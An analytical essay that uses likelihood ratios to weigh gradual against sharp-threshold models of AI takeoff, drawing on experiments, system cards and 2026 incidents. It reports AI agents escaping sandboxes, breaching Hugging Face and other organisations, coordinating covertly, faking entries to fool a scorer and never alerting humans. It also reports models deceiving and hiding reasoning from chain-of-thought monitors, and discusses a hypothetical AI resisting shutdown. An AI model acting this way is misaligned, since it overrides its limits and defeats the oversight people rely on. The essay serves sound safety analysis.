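The Epoch index gives a rough idea of what doubling algorithmic progress would do. Algorithms that improve threefold a year add about 7 points, and training runs that grow four- or fivefold a year add about 10. The total of 17 is slightly more than the 15 points a year the index has gained since late 2024. Doubling algorithmic progress would add another 7 points a year.

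No such increase had appeared by June 2026. The index kept rising at the same rate while AI went from writing a small part of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. A strong loop would probably have raised that rate by then, unless slower growth in training runs had offset it. The index rose faster from June to November, but the scores are so uncertain that the true pace could be barely above the old one or well above the 22 points a year that a doubling of algorithmic progress would bring. Two or three more record-setting models should show which.

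### What this does to the odds

The record seems to count against a middle stage of one month. Coding agents had been in use for 21 months by November 2026, and several generations of models had come out in that time. Davidson's forecasts suggest what a gradualist would have expected. He gave about a 10% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of AI research to all of it in less than a year, 30% in less than three years and 70% in less than ten. A stage of at least 21 months would then be about 80% likely under the gradual model. If it is 10% likely under the sharp-threshold model, the likelihood ratio is 8 to 1 in favour of the gradual model.

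One reply is that the stage Yudkowsky meant, in which AI can redesign AI, hasn't begun, and that today's agents only speed up typing and tuning. The evidence gives this reply some support. AI contributed little to the speedrun, most estimates put the feedback loop's strength well below 1, and on Anthropic's index Claude led almost none of the research until 2026. If the stage began only in the middle of 2026, it has lasted a few months, which is too short to count against any forecast except a confident one of the exact month.

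The reply that the stage of AI-driven AI research hasn't begun is a stronger defense of the sharp-threshold model the more likely it was to be true. Suppose that, if the stage hasn't begun, the record is equally probable under the sharp-threshold and gradual models.

| Chance that the stage has begun, under the sharp-threshold model | Ratio for the gradual model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
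| 20% | 1.2 |

Yudkowsky's example from 2021 suggests a fairly high ratio. He described a company using a forerunner of the decisive AI inside its laboratory, where it was "tentatively helping to build smaller AIs". The company would then put the next generation to work on itself, and events would move quickly from there. Claude already does much more than tentatively help build its successors. But Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possible path, so the example doesn't commit him to much, and a ratio of about 2 seems fair.

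The reply also makes the model more specific. Astral Codex Ten points out that Yudkowsky now needs a middle range of ability in which better AI helps research no more than AI that already helps a little, until an AI arrives that can do everything. Human laboratories don't work this way. In some, interns do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems.

The absence of a doubling in the speed of progress so far does little to support or undermine either model. Davidson guessed that AI which automated 20% of the mental work in AI research would make progress 1.3 times as fast, and that 40% would make it 1.8 times as fast. By that estimate, Anthropic's 26% would make progress perhaps 1.4 times as fast, if leading a piece of work is the same as automating it. Few people expected a larger speedup by now. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert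 gave a 20% chance that progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

If AI came to do nearly all AI research and the pace still didn't double, that would count against Christiano and Yudkowsky, who both expect the feedback to become very strong. It would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of bottlenecks in research.

The gradual and sharp pictures also differ in the kind of improvement AI makes. In the gradual picture, AI does ordinary research somewhat faster, producing improvements such as better code, data and training methods that other companies can copy. In the sharp picture, an AI reworks its own thinking in ways that are of little use to other models. As far as the companies describe them, AI's contributions so far are of the ordinary kind.

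The two models' predictions will differ most clearly after the first lasting doubling of the pace of AI research. Christiano's guess was that the next doubling would take about six months. On Yudkowsky's account, it should take days or weeks, and there may not be time to measure it. If a gap of at least four months between the doublings has a probability of 70% under the gradual model and 10% under the sharp-threshold model, seeing one would favour the gradual model by 7 to 1, and a shorter gap would favour the sharp-threshold model by 3 to 1. Even a four-month gap, which would favour the gradual model, would leave people little time to find and repair a fault in an AI.

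## Whether alignment methods keep working as models grow stronger

Finding a fault in time is only useful if people can still repair it. To do so they rely on alignment methods, which include training techniques and ways of checking a model. Developers create these methods using current models and then apply them to stronger ones. In the gradual model of risk, a method gets visibly worse as AI models improve, and people repair or replace it. In the sharp-threshold model, the method may keep working, or even seem to work better, until the step at which it fails for good.

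### The sharp left turn

The second prediction got its usual name, the "sharp left turn", in 2022, when Soares published *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects some team to build an AI that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training on the tasks it does best. He predicts that the AI's good behaviour won't carry over to these new domains along with its abilities.

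Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. OpenMind teaches an AI to let certain characters, marked as operators, remove it from a game. It also teaches the AI not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. All of this works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the turn, the training that made the AI think more accurately still holds, but the shutdown training fails, and the AI starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive people when that is useful.

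This could happen because the training is consistent with more than one motive. An AI that defers to people and one that has only learned to leave when a marked character appears will behave identically in the games. They differ only in situations unlike the games, such as those where no character is marked.

Soares expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new domains because every domain teaches the same lessons about reasoning. False beliefs cause failure in both chemistry and chess, so training in either pushes an AI towards the same general skill. He sees no comparable pressure towards the developers' aims, since an AI can reason well while pursuing almost any aim. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Hunger and sexual desire led our ancestors to leave descendants, but people didn't adopt genetic fitness as their goal when they became able to reason about it, and they invented condoms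 to have sex without having children.

The prediction combines three claims:

1. An AI's capabilities carry over to many domains for which nobody trained it.
2. The alignment methods that worked before this transition stop working during it.
3. People don't notice in time, or they notice but can't find new methods in time.

None of these claims requires a jump in capability. They could hold even if the transition took a year, as long as people failed to find new methods in that time. The transition would be sudden if many skills depended on one missing ability, such as lasting memory or an understanding of how the AI's own training works. Soares adds that the AI needn't improve itself, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

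A gradualist can accept the first claim and reject the other two. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, and developers keep giving these AIs new tools, yet people rarely, if ever, catch the AIs plotting. Good behaviour has therefore already generalised somewhat beyond the training data.

The forum post *Sharp Left Turn* describes the sharp left turn as a claim about a mechanism that would break alignment once capabilities generalise widely enough, and objects to treating it as a simple observation that capabilities have generalised further than alignment. This is a fair reading of Soares, but it means that today's chatbots can hardly test the claim. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* contrasts the claim with the opposite thesis, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and tries to reconcile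 the two partly by considering how closely people supervise the AI. Alignment methods might then keep working while people check most of an AI's work, but fail when it learns and acts alone for long periods.

### Three ways for a method to break

Leo Gao, in *takes on takeoff*, describes three kinds of change that could defeat an older method:

- **A breakthrough.** Somebody discovers a technique that nobody had thought of or managed to get working.
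- **Different cognition at scale.** An idea that failed in small models starts to work in large ones, or a large model's internal structure reorganises without any new technique.
- **More of the same cognition.** The internal mechanism hardly changes, but something in it passes a threshold and the behaviour changes a lot.

Competition between companies would not necessarily help if larger AIs think differently from smaller ones. Many teams could find that the same idea now works, so none would gain a large lead, but the resulting AIs could still respond to alignment training very differently from earlier ones. Christiano's argument that capability jumps are rare in crowded fields doesn't rule this out.

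Gao is more hopeful about AI crossing the threshold through more of the same cognition than through a breakthrough, because developers might then find properties that hold on both sides. In one of his examples, an AI's concepts drift slowly away from its developers' concepts as it grows, until at some point it begins to deceive them. Developers who could measure the drift would have a warning before the behaviour changed. Experiments that enlarge one kind of model mostly provide evidence about this case, and much less about a breakthrough.

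### Abrupt and smooth failures in early experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained AIs in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They rewarded each AI for a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal. They kept the proxy fixed and made the AI more capable, mainly by giving it 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters. With five of the nine proxies, stronger AIs did worse on the real goal. In four of those five cases, the AI's behaviour changed abruptly at some size.

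In one of the traffic simulations, the AI controlled cars that were joining a highway. It was rewarded for a high average speed, as a proxy for the real goal of short journeys. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars, so the many cars already on the highway kept their speed while the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Stopping is a different strategy from merging, so the smaller networks' results showed no sign of it. Pan and colleagues conclude that extending visible trends won't catch every failure of this kind.

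This is good evidence that a fixed method can fail without warning. It doesn't show how often real methods fail, because Pan and colleagues chose faulty proxies on purpose. It also doesn't show that people couldn't respond, since anyone who measured journey times would have seen the problem at once.

Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) reported a much smoother pattern in language models. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers human judges would prefer. Gao and colleagues used one fixed reward model in place of the human judges. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimised language models against the imitations and tracked the fixed model's scores.

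The true score first rises and then falls as training takes the language model further from its starting point. If *d* is the distance (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), the score under reinforcement learning is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives the distance *d*\* at which the score is highest. If *x* is the distance as a multiple of *d*\*, the score as a share of its maximum is *x*(1 − ln *x*), whatever the constants are.

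| Distance, as a multiple of *d*\* | True score, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |

The second half of the distance to the peak adds only 15% of the gain, so a developer who could measure the true score would see progress slow well before it reversed. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which let Gao and colleagues predict the score a given model would reach. Larger language models reached their best score at about the same distance as smaller ones, so the method didn't fail sooner for them.

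*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. But the failure is predictable only in some respects. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for how the result depends on the amount of preference data.

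The abrupt and smooth results are compatible. A traffic AI's results can change abruptly when it switches to a new strategy. A language model's score is an average over many answers, so many small faults can add up to a smooth decline. In both experiments, the researchers knew the real goal and could measure it. People will see a method getting worse only if they can also do this, and Soares is worried about the case in which they can't.

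### How errors change with size and task length

A wrong goal is more dangerous if an AI pursues it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error the model repeats every time, and variance is the scatter between attempts. "Incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. An AI that consistently pursued a wrong goal would have low incoherence.

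When Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family were tested on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, their errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This held even across different attempts at the same task. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although that second trend was noisy.

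Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AIs to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. That would count against the sharp-threshold model, in which an AI has to follow a hidden plan reliably. But incoherence is only the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a stronger model cuts its error from 40 points to 10 and its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. The consistent part of its error has fallen from 20 points to 2, which is reassuring. But if the AI could average ten independent attempts, its variance would fall from 8 points to 0.8, and the consistent part would make up 71% of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging does reduce variance this way, though they point out that an AI acting in the world usually can't go back and try again.

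They also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors disappear. Pan's traffic AI had this problem. The study mostly used tasks with known answers, so an AI that answered correctly while hiding other aims would have shown no error. The results favour the gradual model only slightly.

### Repairs that carry over to larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that repairs can keep up as models grow stronger. The researchers had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents tested the methods on small open models, and each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents optimised scores on three to five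 tests per failure, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted. This is a small version of the experiment needed to address the dispute, since the method stayed the same while the model grew. But a 4.7-fold increase is modest compared with the roughly thousandfold growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

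In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet had been optimising for that same audit, so the score probably overstates how good its work was. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Gao points out that using AI to supervise slightly smarter AI depends on having no big jump in ability between the two.

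The agents' speed is encouraging for gradualists. On average, they passed the best human idea after about six hours, although the 28 human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas. If repairs take hours instead of months, people can correct many more faults during a fast takeoff. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to take longer to fix, because some may appear only when an AI works for days. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability.

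They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the kind of change Soares's prediction is about. He too would expect the repairs to work on today's models. If the transfer to larger models had a 90% chance under the gradual model and an 80% chance under the sharp-threshold model, observing it favours the gradual model by only 1.1 to 1.

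In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain how a series of apparently successful repairs could still end badly. If each AI helps to align the next, an AI might sabotage the work, or the researchers might find no solution and know it. The work might also look convincing but contain systematic mistakes that neither the humans nor the AIs can spot. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues think this last outcome is a serious risk even if every AI involved is honest, because much alignment research depends on judgment and has no score to check against. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied are easier cases because tests for them already exist.

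### What successive system cards report

AI companies publish their own safety results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra does better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often for serious misaligned behaviour. It also resisted 99.79% of prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads), up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold.

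One way developers look for misbehaviour is by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this method got worse. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. In the spring, OpenAI was still reporting that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. According to Forkast, a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

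The decline does little to change the odds between the gradual and sharp-threshold views. Gradualists are right that OpenAI noticed, measured and published it before anything terrible happened, but their opponents are also right that people are losing one of the tools they would need to notice the next failure. The cause of the decline might be more informative. Forkast reports that Astra uses a recurrent design, in which more of the reasoning happens in a form that people can't easily read. If that design caused the decline, a change in architecture weakened the method, and tests on larger versions of the old design would not have predicted it.

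In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it was better at finishing complex tasks but also more likely to continue without permission, sometimes using unsafe outside tools. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with having it push through obstacles.

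OpenAI caught the fall in alignment before the public release, as the gradual model predicts. Alignment fell in the same step that capability rose, which resembles a small left turn. However, Soares expects alignment scores to improve before the turn, so a visible setback is slightly surprising on his view. If such a setback had a 50% chance within a year under the gradual model and a 35% chance under the sharp-threshold model, seeing one favours the gradual model by 1.4 to 1. A repair that lasted through several later AI models would be stronger evidence, but it is too early to look for one.

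### Why falling misbehaviour rates are weak evidence

Both models predict falling rates of misbehaviour, since Soares, like Yudkowsky, expects AIs to behave better before disaster. He notes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make cognitively enhanced chimpanzees any more likely to give up their hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. If falling rates over a year have a 90% chance under the gradual model and an 80% chance under the sharp-threshold model, checking them yields an expected 0.05 bits of evidence or so, as little as the Olympiad bet.

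The rates also reflect changes in method. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed the data for initial training, the grading during reinforcement learning and the training against attacks. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests and respect safety restrictions more reliably. The lower rates suggest that the new methods suit the new model, but they don't show how well the old methods would have worked on it. Similarly, the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 that Barnett and colleagues cite is evidence that developers have so far repaired and replaced their methods fast enough, but not that any single method keeps working as models grow stronger.

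The tests change as well. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models passed them almost every time, and it warns that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign.

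### A test with a fixed method

A better test would hold the method fixed and make the model stronger. It would have five steps:

1. **Fix the method.** Developers write down the training data, the procedure and the amount of alignment training before they see any results. They also decide whether a larger model gets the same number of examples or proportionally more.
2. **Raise capability in several ways.** They apply the method to larger models of one design, to a model with a new architecture and to models that then go through long reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. Some of the models should also work for days with little supervision.
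3. **Use new tasks.** People who don't know the method write tasks that the weaker models couldn't do and that the alignment training didn't cover.
4. **Look inside.** Researchers check whether the same internal mechanism still produces the good behaviour. To make sure that their tools work, they also train some copies to have a hidden aim and see whether the tools find it.
5. **Forecast.** Both camps predict the stronger models' failures from the weaker models' results and publish their probabilities.

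The failure rate should include only tasks the AI can do. Suppose a weak model can do 10 out of 100 tasks and misbehaves in one of them, while a strong model can do 80 and misbehaves in eight. The raw rate rises from 1% to 8%, but each model misbehaves in a tenth of the tasks it can do. Without this correction, a weak model looks well aligned because it can't do much. Researchers also need many tasks to detect small differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehavior from 1% to 2%, they need about 2,300 tasks per model.

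The table shows hypothetical results. The probabilities are illustrations, and each camp would have to replace them with its own.

| Hypothetical result | Chance under the gradual model | Chance under the sharp-threshold model | Likelihood ratio | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures stay rare on new tasks, and the internal mechanism stays the same | 30% | 15% | 2 for gradual | The method lasts over this range |
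| Failures increase about as much as the weaker models' results predicted | 45% | 15% | 3 for gradual | The method wears out visibly |
| Behaviour stays good, but a different mechanism produces it or the tools no longer work | 15% | 40% | 2.7 for sharp | Earlier good behaviour is a poor guide to later behaviour |
| Failures jump far above the forecast while abilities carry over to the new tasks | 10% | 30% | 3 for sharp | The method can fail without warning |

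With these numbers, the test would provide about 0.65 bits of information on average, roughly thirteen times as much as another year of falling rates. The third result is the main reason for looking inside the AI models. A test of behaviour alone would count it as a success for the gradual model, even though it is the most likely outcome under the sharp-threshold model.

The test would also address what Soares says could change his mind. He mentions a technical understanding of intelligence, and seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He couldn't describe the thresholds but hoped to recognise them when he saw them. Supporters of his view would have to name some before the test, because otherwise they could answer any good result by saying that the turn comes later. Gradualists would have to say beforehand how large a jump in failures they would accept as evidence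 against their view.

Developers could run a cheaper version of this test now by applying the alignment training of 2023, unchanged, to a base model from each year since. The Epoch index rose by about 48 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2, which is more than three years of progress at the recent rate. But the training data of newer base models probably includes a lot of text by well-behaved chatbots, which could make the old method look better than it is.

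If a method fails in the test, researchers should repair it and test the repaired version on stronger models. The gradual model holds only if repairs last longer than they take to make. At the recent rate of progress, a repair that works for another seven points on the Epoch index lasts about six months, which is enough if the next one takes three months to find. If each repair works for only two points, it lasts about seven weeks, and developers fall further behind with every model even though they can see each failure.

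## Smaller failures before a large one

People learn most about a future catastrophe from repairing failures that resemble it. A precursor failure is a smaller, survivable failure of this kind. Under the gradual model, precursor failures come before any catastrophe and grow as AI becomes more powerful, and people learn from each one how to prevent the next. Under the sharp-threshold model, precursor failures may never occur. If they do, people may mistake them for good news, or may understand them and still find no lasting remedy.

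Yudkowsky describes all three possibilities in Yudkowsky and Christiano. His example of the first is the September 11, 2001 attacks. Nobody had to fly a small plane into a building and kill 100 people before others flew large planes into buildings and killed 3,000. He adds that a smaller attack beforehand wouldn't have surprised him, but that the world would still have responded to the two very differently. For the second, he describes operators who mistake an AI's growing caution for success. If they are alarmed instead, he expects them to stop, try to align the AI, and fail. He expects somebody else to then go ahead. He also doubts that alarm leads to sensible action, since even during Covid governments didn't rush to build more vaccine factories.

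Whether September 11 had a smaller precursor depends on what counts as one. In 1993 terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center and killed six people. That bombing qualifies if a precursor only needs the same target and a similar aim, but not if it has to involve a plane. If it does qualify, September 11 is a case where a warning didn't prevent the larger attack. Both camps therefore need to define "precursor" before they count cases.

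### What makes a failure a precursor

Three things matter most:

- **Similar cause.** The failure comes from something that could also produce the catastrophe, such as training that rewards an AI for getting round its limits. A mistake in a network setting is a weaker match.
- **Similar behaviour.** The AI acts against its instructions, evades controls, gathers access it wasn't given or hides what it does.
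- **Real stakes.** The AI affects people or systems outside the laboratory. The blackmail that Yudkowsky and Soares cite took place in a staged scenario, so it fails this criterion.

Real stakes matter because an AI may behave differently if it recognises a test, and because people respond differently when a failure harms somebody.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were meant to have no internet access. Agents escaped the sandboxes and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical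 report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' records for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found one another through a message board they had improvised inside an OpenAI service. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

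OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues give a different explanation. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden code for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and reject a code obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer in their reasoning and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' attempts. These counts are rough because an AI model classified the reasoning. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent got the code, so the attack couldn't have improved any agent's score.

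The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part. None alerted a human, and only three to six of about 1,300 agents considered it. In about 7% of the records, agents had faked some entries to fool the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak attempts to fool people.

The stakes were real but modest, and the behaviour closely matches what people fear. Hundreds of AIs knowingly evaded controls and pooled what they learned, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. The cause matches only in part. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for getting round limits, and that they probed their surroundings more and more as one training run went on. But the test itself also drove the behaviour. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had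 ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The agents were also trying to pass a test, not to hold power for its own sake. In the incentive argument, a hostile AI would wait for a better opportunity, but these agents had little reason to wait because their runs would end within days. The attack is therefore a very weak test of that argument.

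### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Dates in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Started a message board and reached the internet during training | One team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the July outage didn't know about the board |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service | Investigated an alert, found the board and let the test continue |
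| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Closed the known flaw and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Built a new board and reached the internet again | Had already restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own computers | Responded to an alert, connected it to Hugging Face and stopped the test |

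The repair of early July failed quickly. The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were exchanging messages again. OpenAI had closed the flaw that gave agents administrator access but hadn't changed the habits that made them look for such flaws. The research model had even gone through training while the first message board existed. The recurrence shows that the diagnosis was incomplete, but not that a full diagnosis would have failed too.

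The 19 July incident is more worrying. Agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control without having to repeat the earlier agents' work. Failures can therefore build on one another even if each AI runs for only a few days, which makes incomplete repairs more dangerous.

### Anthropic's three breaches

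OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The breaches took place between April and July. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three victims hadn't noticed.

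Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, writes that Anthropic blamed the breaches on a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, which had left internet access open, and said the models hadn't deliberately tried to escape. The stakes were as real as in OpenAI's case, but the breaches are weak evidence about the models' motives, because the cause was largely human error and the models had been told to hack.

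The three incidents are more informative about detection. Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). If each incident occurred in a single run, reviewers who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one. For a 90% chance, they would have had to read more than half of the runs. Companies that check only a small sample of their records will probably miss most failures this rare.

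### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it, although it found and shut down one more version four days later. It also delayed its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic suspended its hacking tests and, according to a partly automated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), halted some training for a time. In Congress, two representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes one of them citing the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill.

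OpenAI's new rules bar high-risk tests from having any direct or indirect route to the internet. Automatic monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI wants them to cover all work in which a model can use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert from a monitor is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI has also promised to set thresholds for intervening during training, when much of the behaviour began.

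OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved them with this incident in mind, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar failure. The monitors also rely partly on the chain of thought, which became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra.

The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra soon showed a related tendency to carry on without permission. This was much less serious than the July attack, but the new rules hadn't removed the tendency.

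According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Wijk and colleagues had agreed to leave that question out. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. Some of the attackers ran on the same model, and the team couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### How commentators read the attack

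OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it would pace its models' capabilities if its safeguards fell behind. This is close to what the gradual model predicts, a failure that people survive, study and correct. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sees a systems problem more than an alignment problem and wants the incident described in the dry style of an air-crash report. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says that "little" about the attack was new and asks why people paid attention this time. If little was new, the attack supports the gradualists' claim that serious problems will resemble those of earlier systems.

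Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* is closer to the other side's worry. It says such an event has gone from "obviously about to happen" to "has actually happened". It also raises the possibility that OpenAI confessed only because law enforcement was already investigating, and asks "how many times have things like this happened without us knowing about them?" Anthropic's discovery nine days after OpenAI's disclosure shows the question was fair. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail.

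Astral Codex Ten also raises the question of whether the agents would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. In the one relevant case in the records, an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. One case is too little evidence to answer the question, especially as the same agents were breaking into a company at the time.

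### What the record favours

This failure is evidence for the gradual model. It was large, public and survivable, and it grew out of the familiar problem of reward hacking. Both companies stopped work and changed their rules because of it. It also exposed the failures at Anthropic. But Yudkowsky had said that an event of this kind wouldn't surprise him. If it had an 80% chance of happening under the gradual model and a 50% chance under the sharp-threshold model, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 in favour of the gradual model.

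The late detection and the failed repair favour the sharp-threshold model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Given that an attack like this has happened, a detection delay of weeks and a quick recurrence might be 40% likely under the gradual model and 60% likely under the sharp-threshold model. That ratio of 1.5 in favour of the sharp-threshold model almost cancels out the earlier judgment in favour of the gradual one.

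Much of the remaining evidence doesn't favour either model. Under both models, training can produce motives that developers didn't intend, and neither has much bearing on a testing partner's network settings. The lack of serious attempts to deceive people is reassuring about these agents, but it is also hard to interpret, because they believed that their score depended on an automatic scorer and so had little reason to deceive people.

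### Patterns that would separate the models

One useful pattern is how the size of failures changes over time. Many kinds of accident roughly follow a power law, in which an incident at least as large as the previous record has a probability of

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ times the old record}) = m^{-\alpha}$$

where a smaller α means more very large incidents. The table shows how often a new record would be much larger than the old one.

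| New record, compared with the old one | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 times as large | 10% | 32% |
| At least 30 times as large | 3% | 18% |
| At least 100 times as large | 1% | 10% |

The middle row corresponds to Yudkowsky's step from 100 deaths to 3,000. Even a smooth pattern sometimes includes a jump that large. A hundredfold step would be stronger evidence. If such a step had a 30% chance under the sharp-threshold model, seeing one would favour that model by between 3 and 30 to 1. This assumes that the pattern stays the same as AI improves, which it may not. People would also have to choose the measure of size in advance, such as the cost of the damage or the number of outside systems that an AI reached. The test can't be used if the next record is the catastrophe itself, because nobody would be left to observe the result.

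A second pattern to look for is the return of a cause that a company has repaired. This test works only if the company names the cause when it announces the repair, or it can describe any recurrence as a new problem. Suppose a repaired cause returns within a year 30% of the time under the gradual model and 60% of the time under Yudkowsky's version of the sharp-threshold model. Five independent repairs that all held would favour the gradual model by about 16 to 1, and five that all failed would favour Yudkowsky's version by 32 to 1. Soares expects repairs to work until the sharp left turn, so repairs that held would be only weak evidence against his version.

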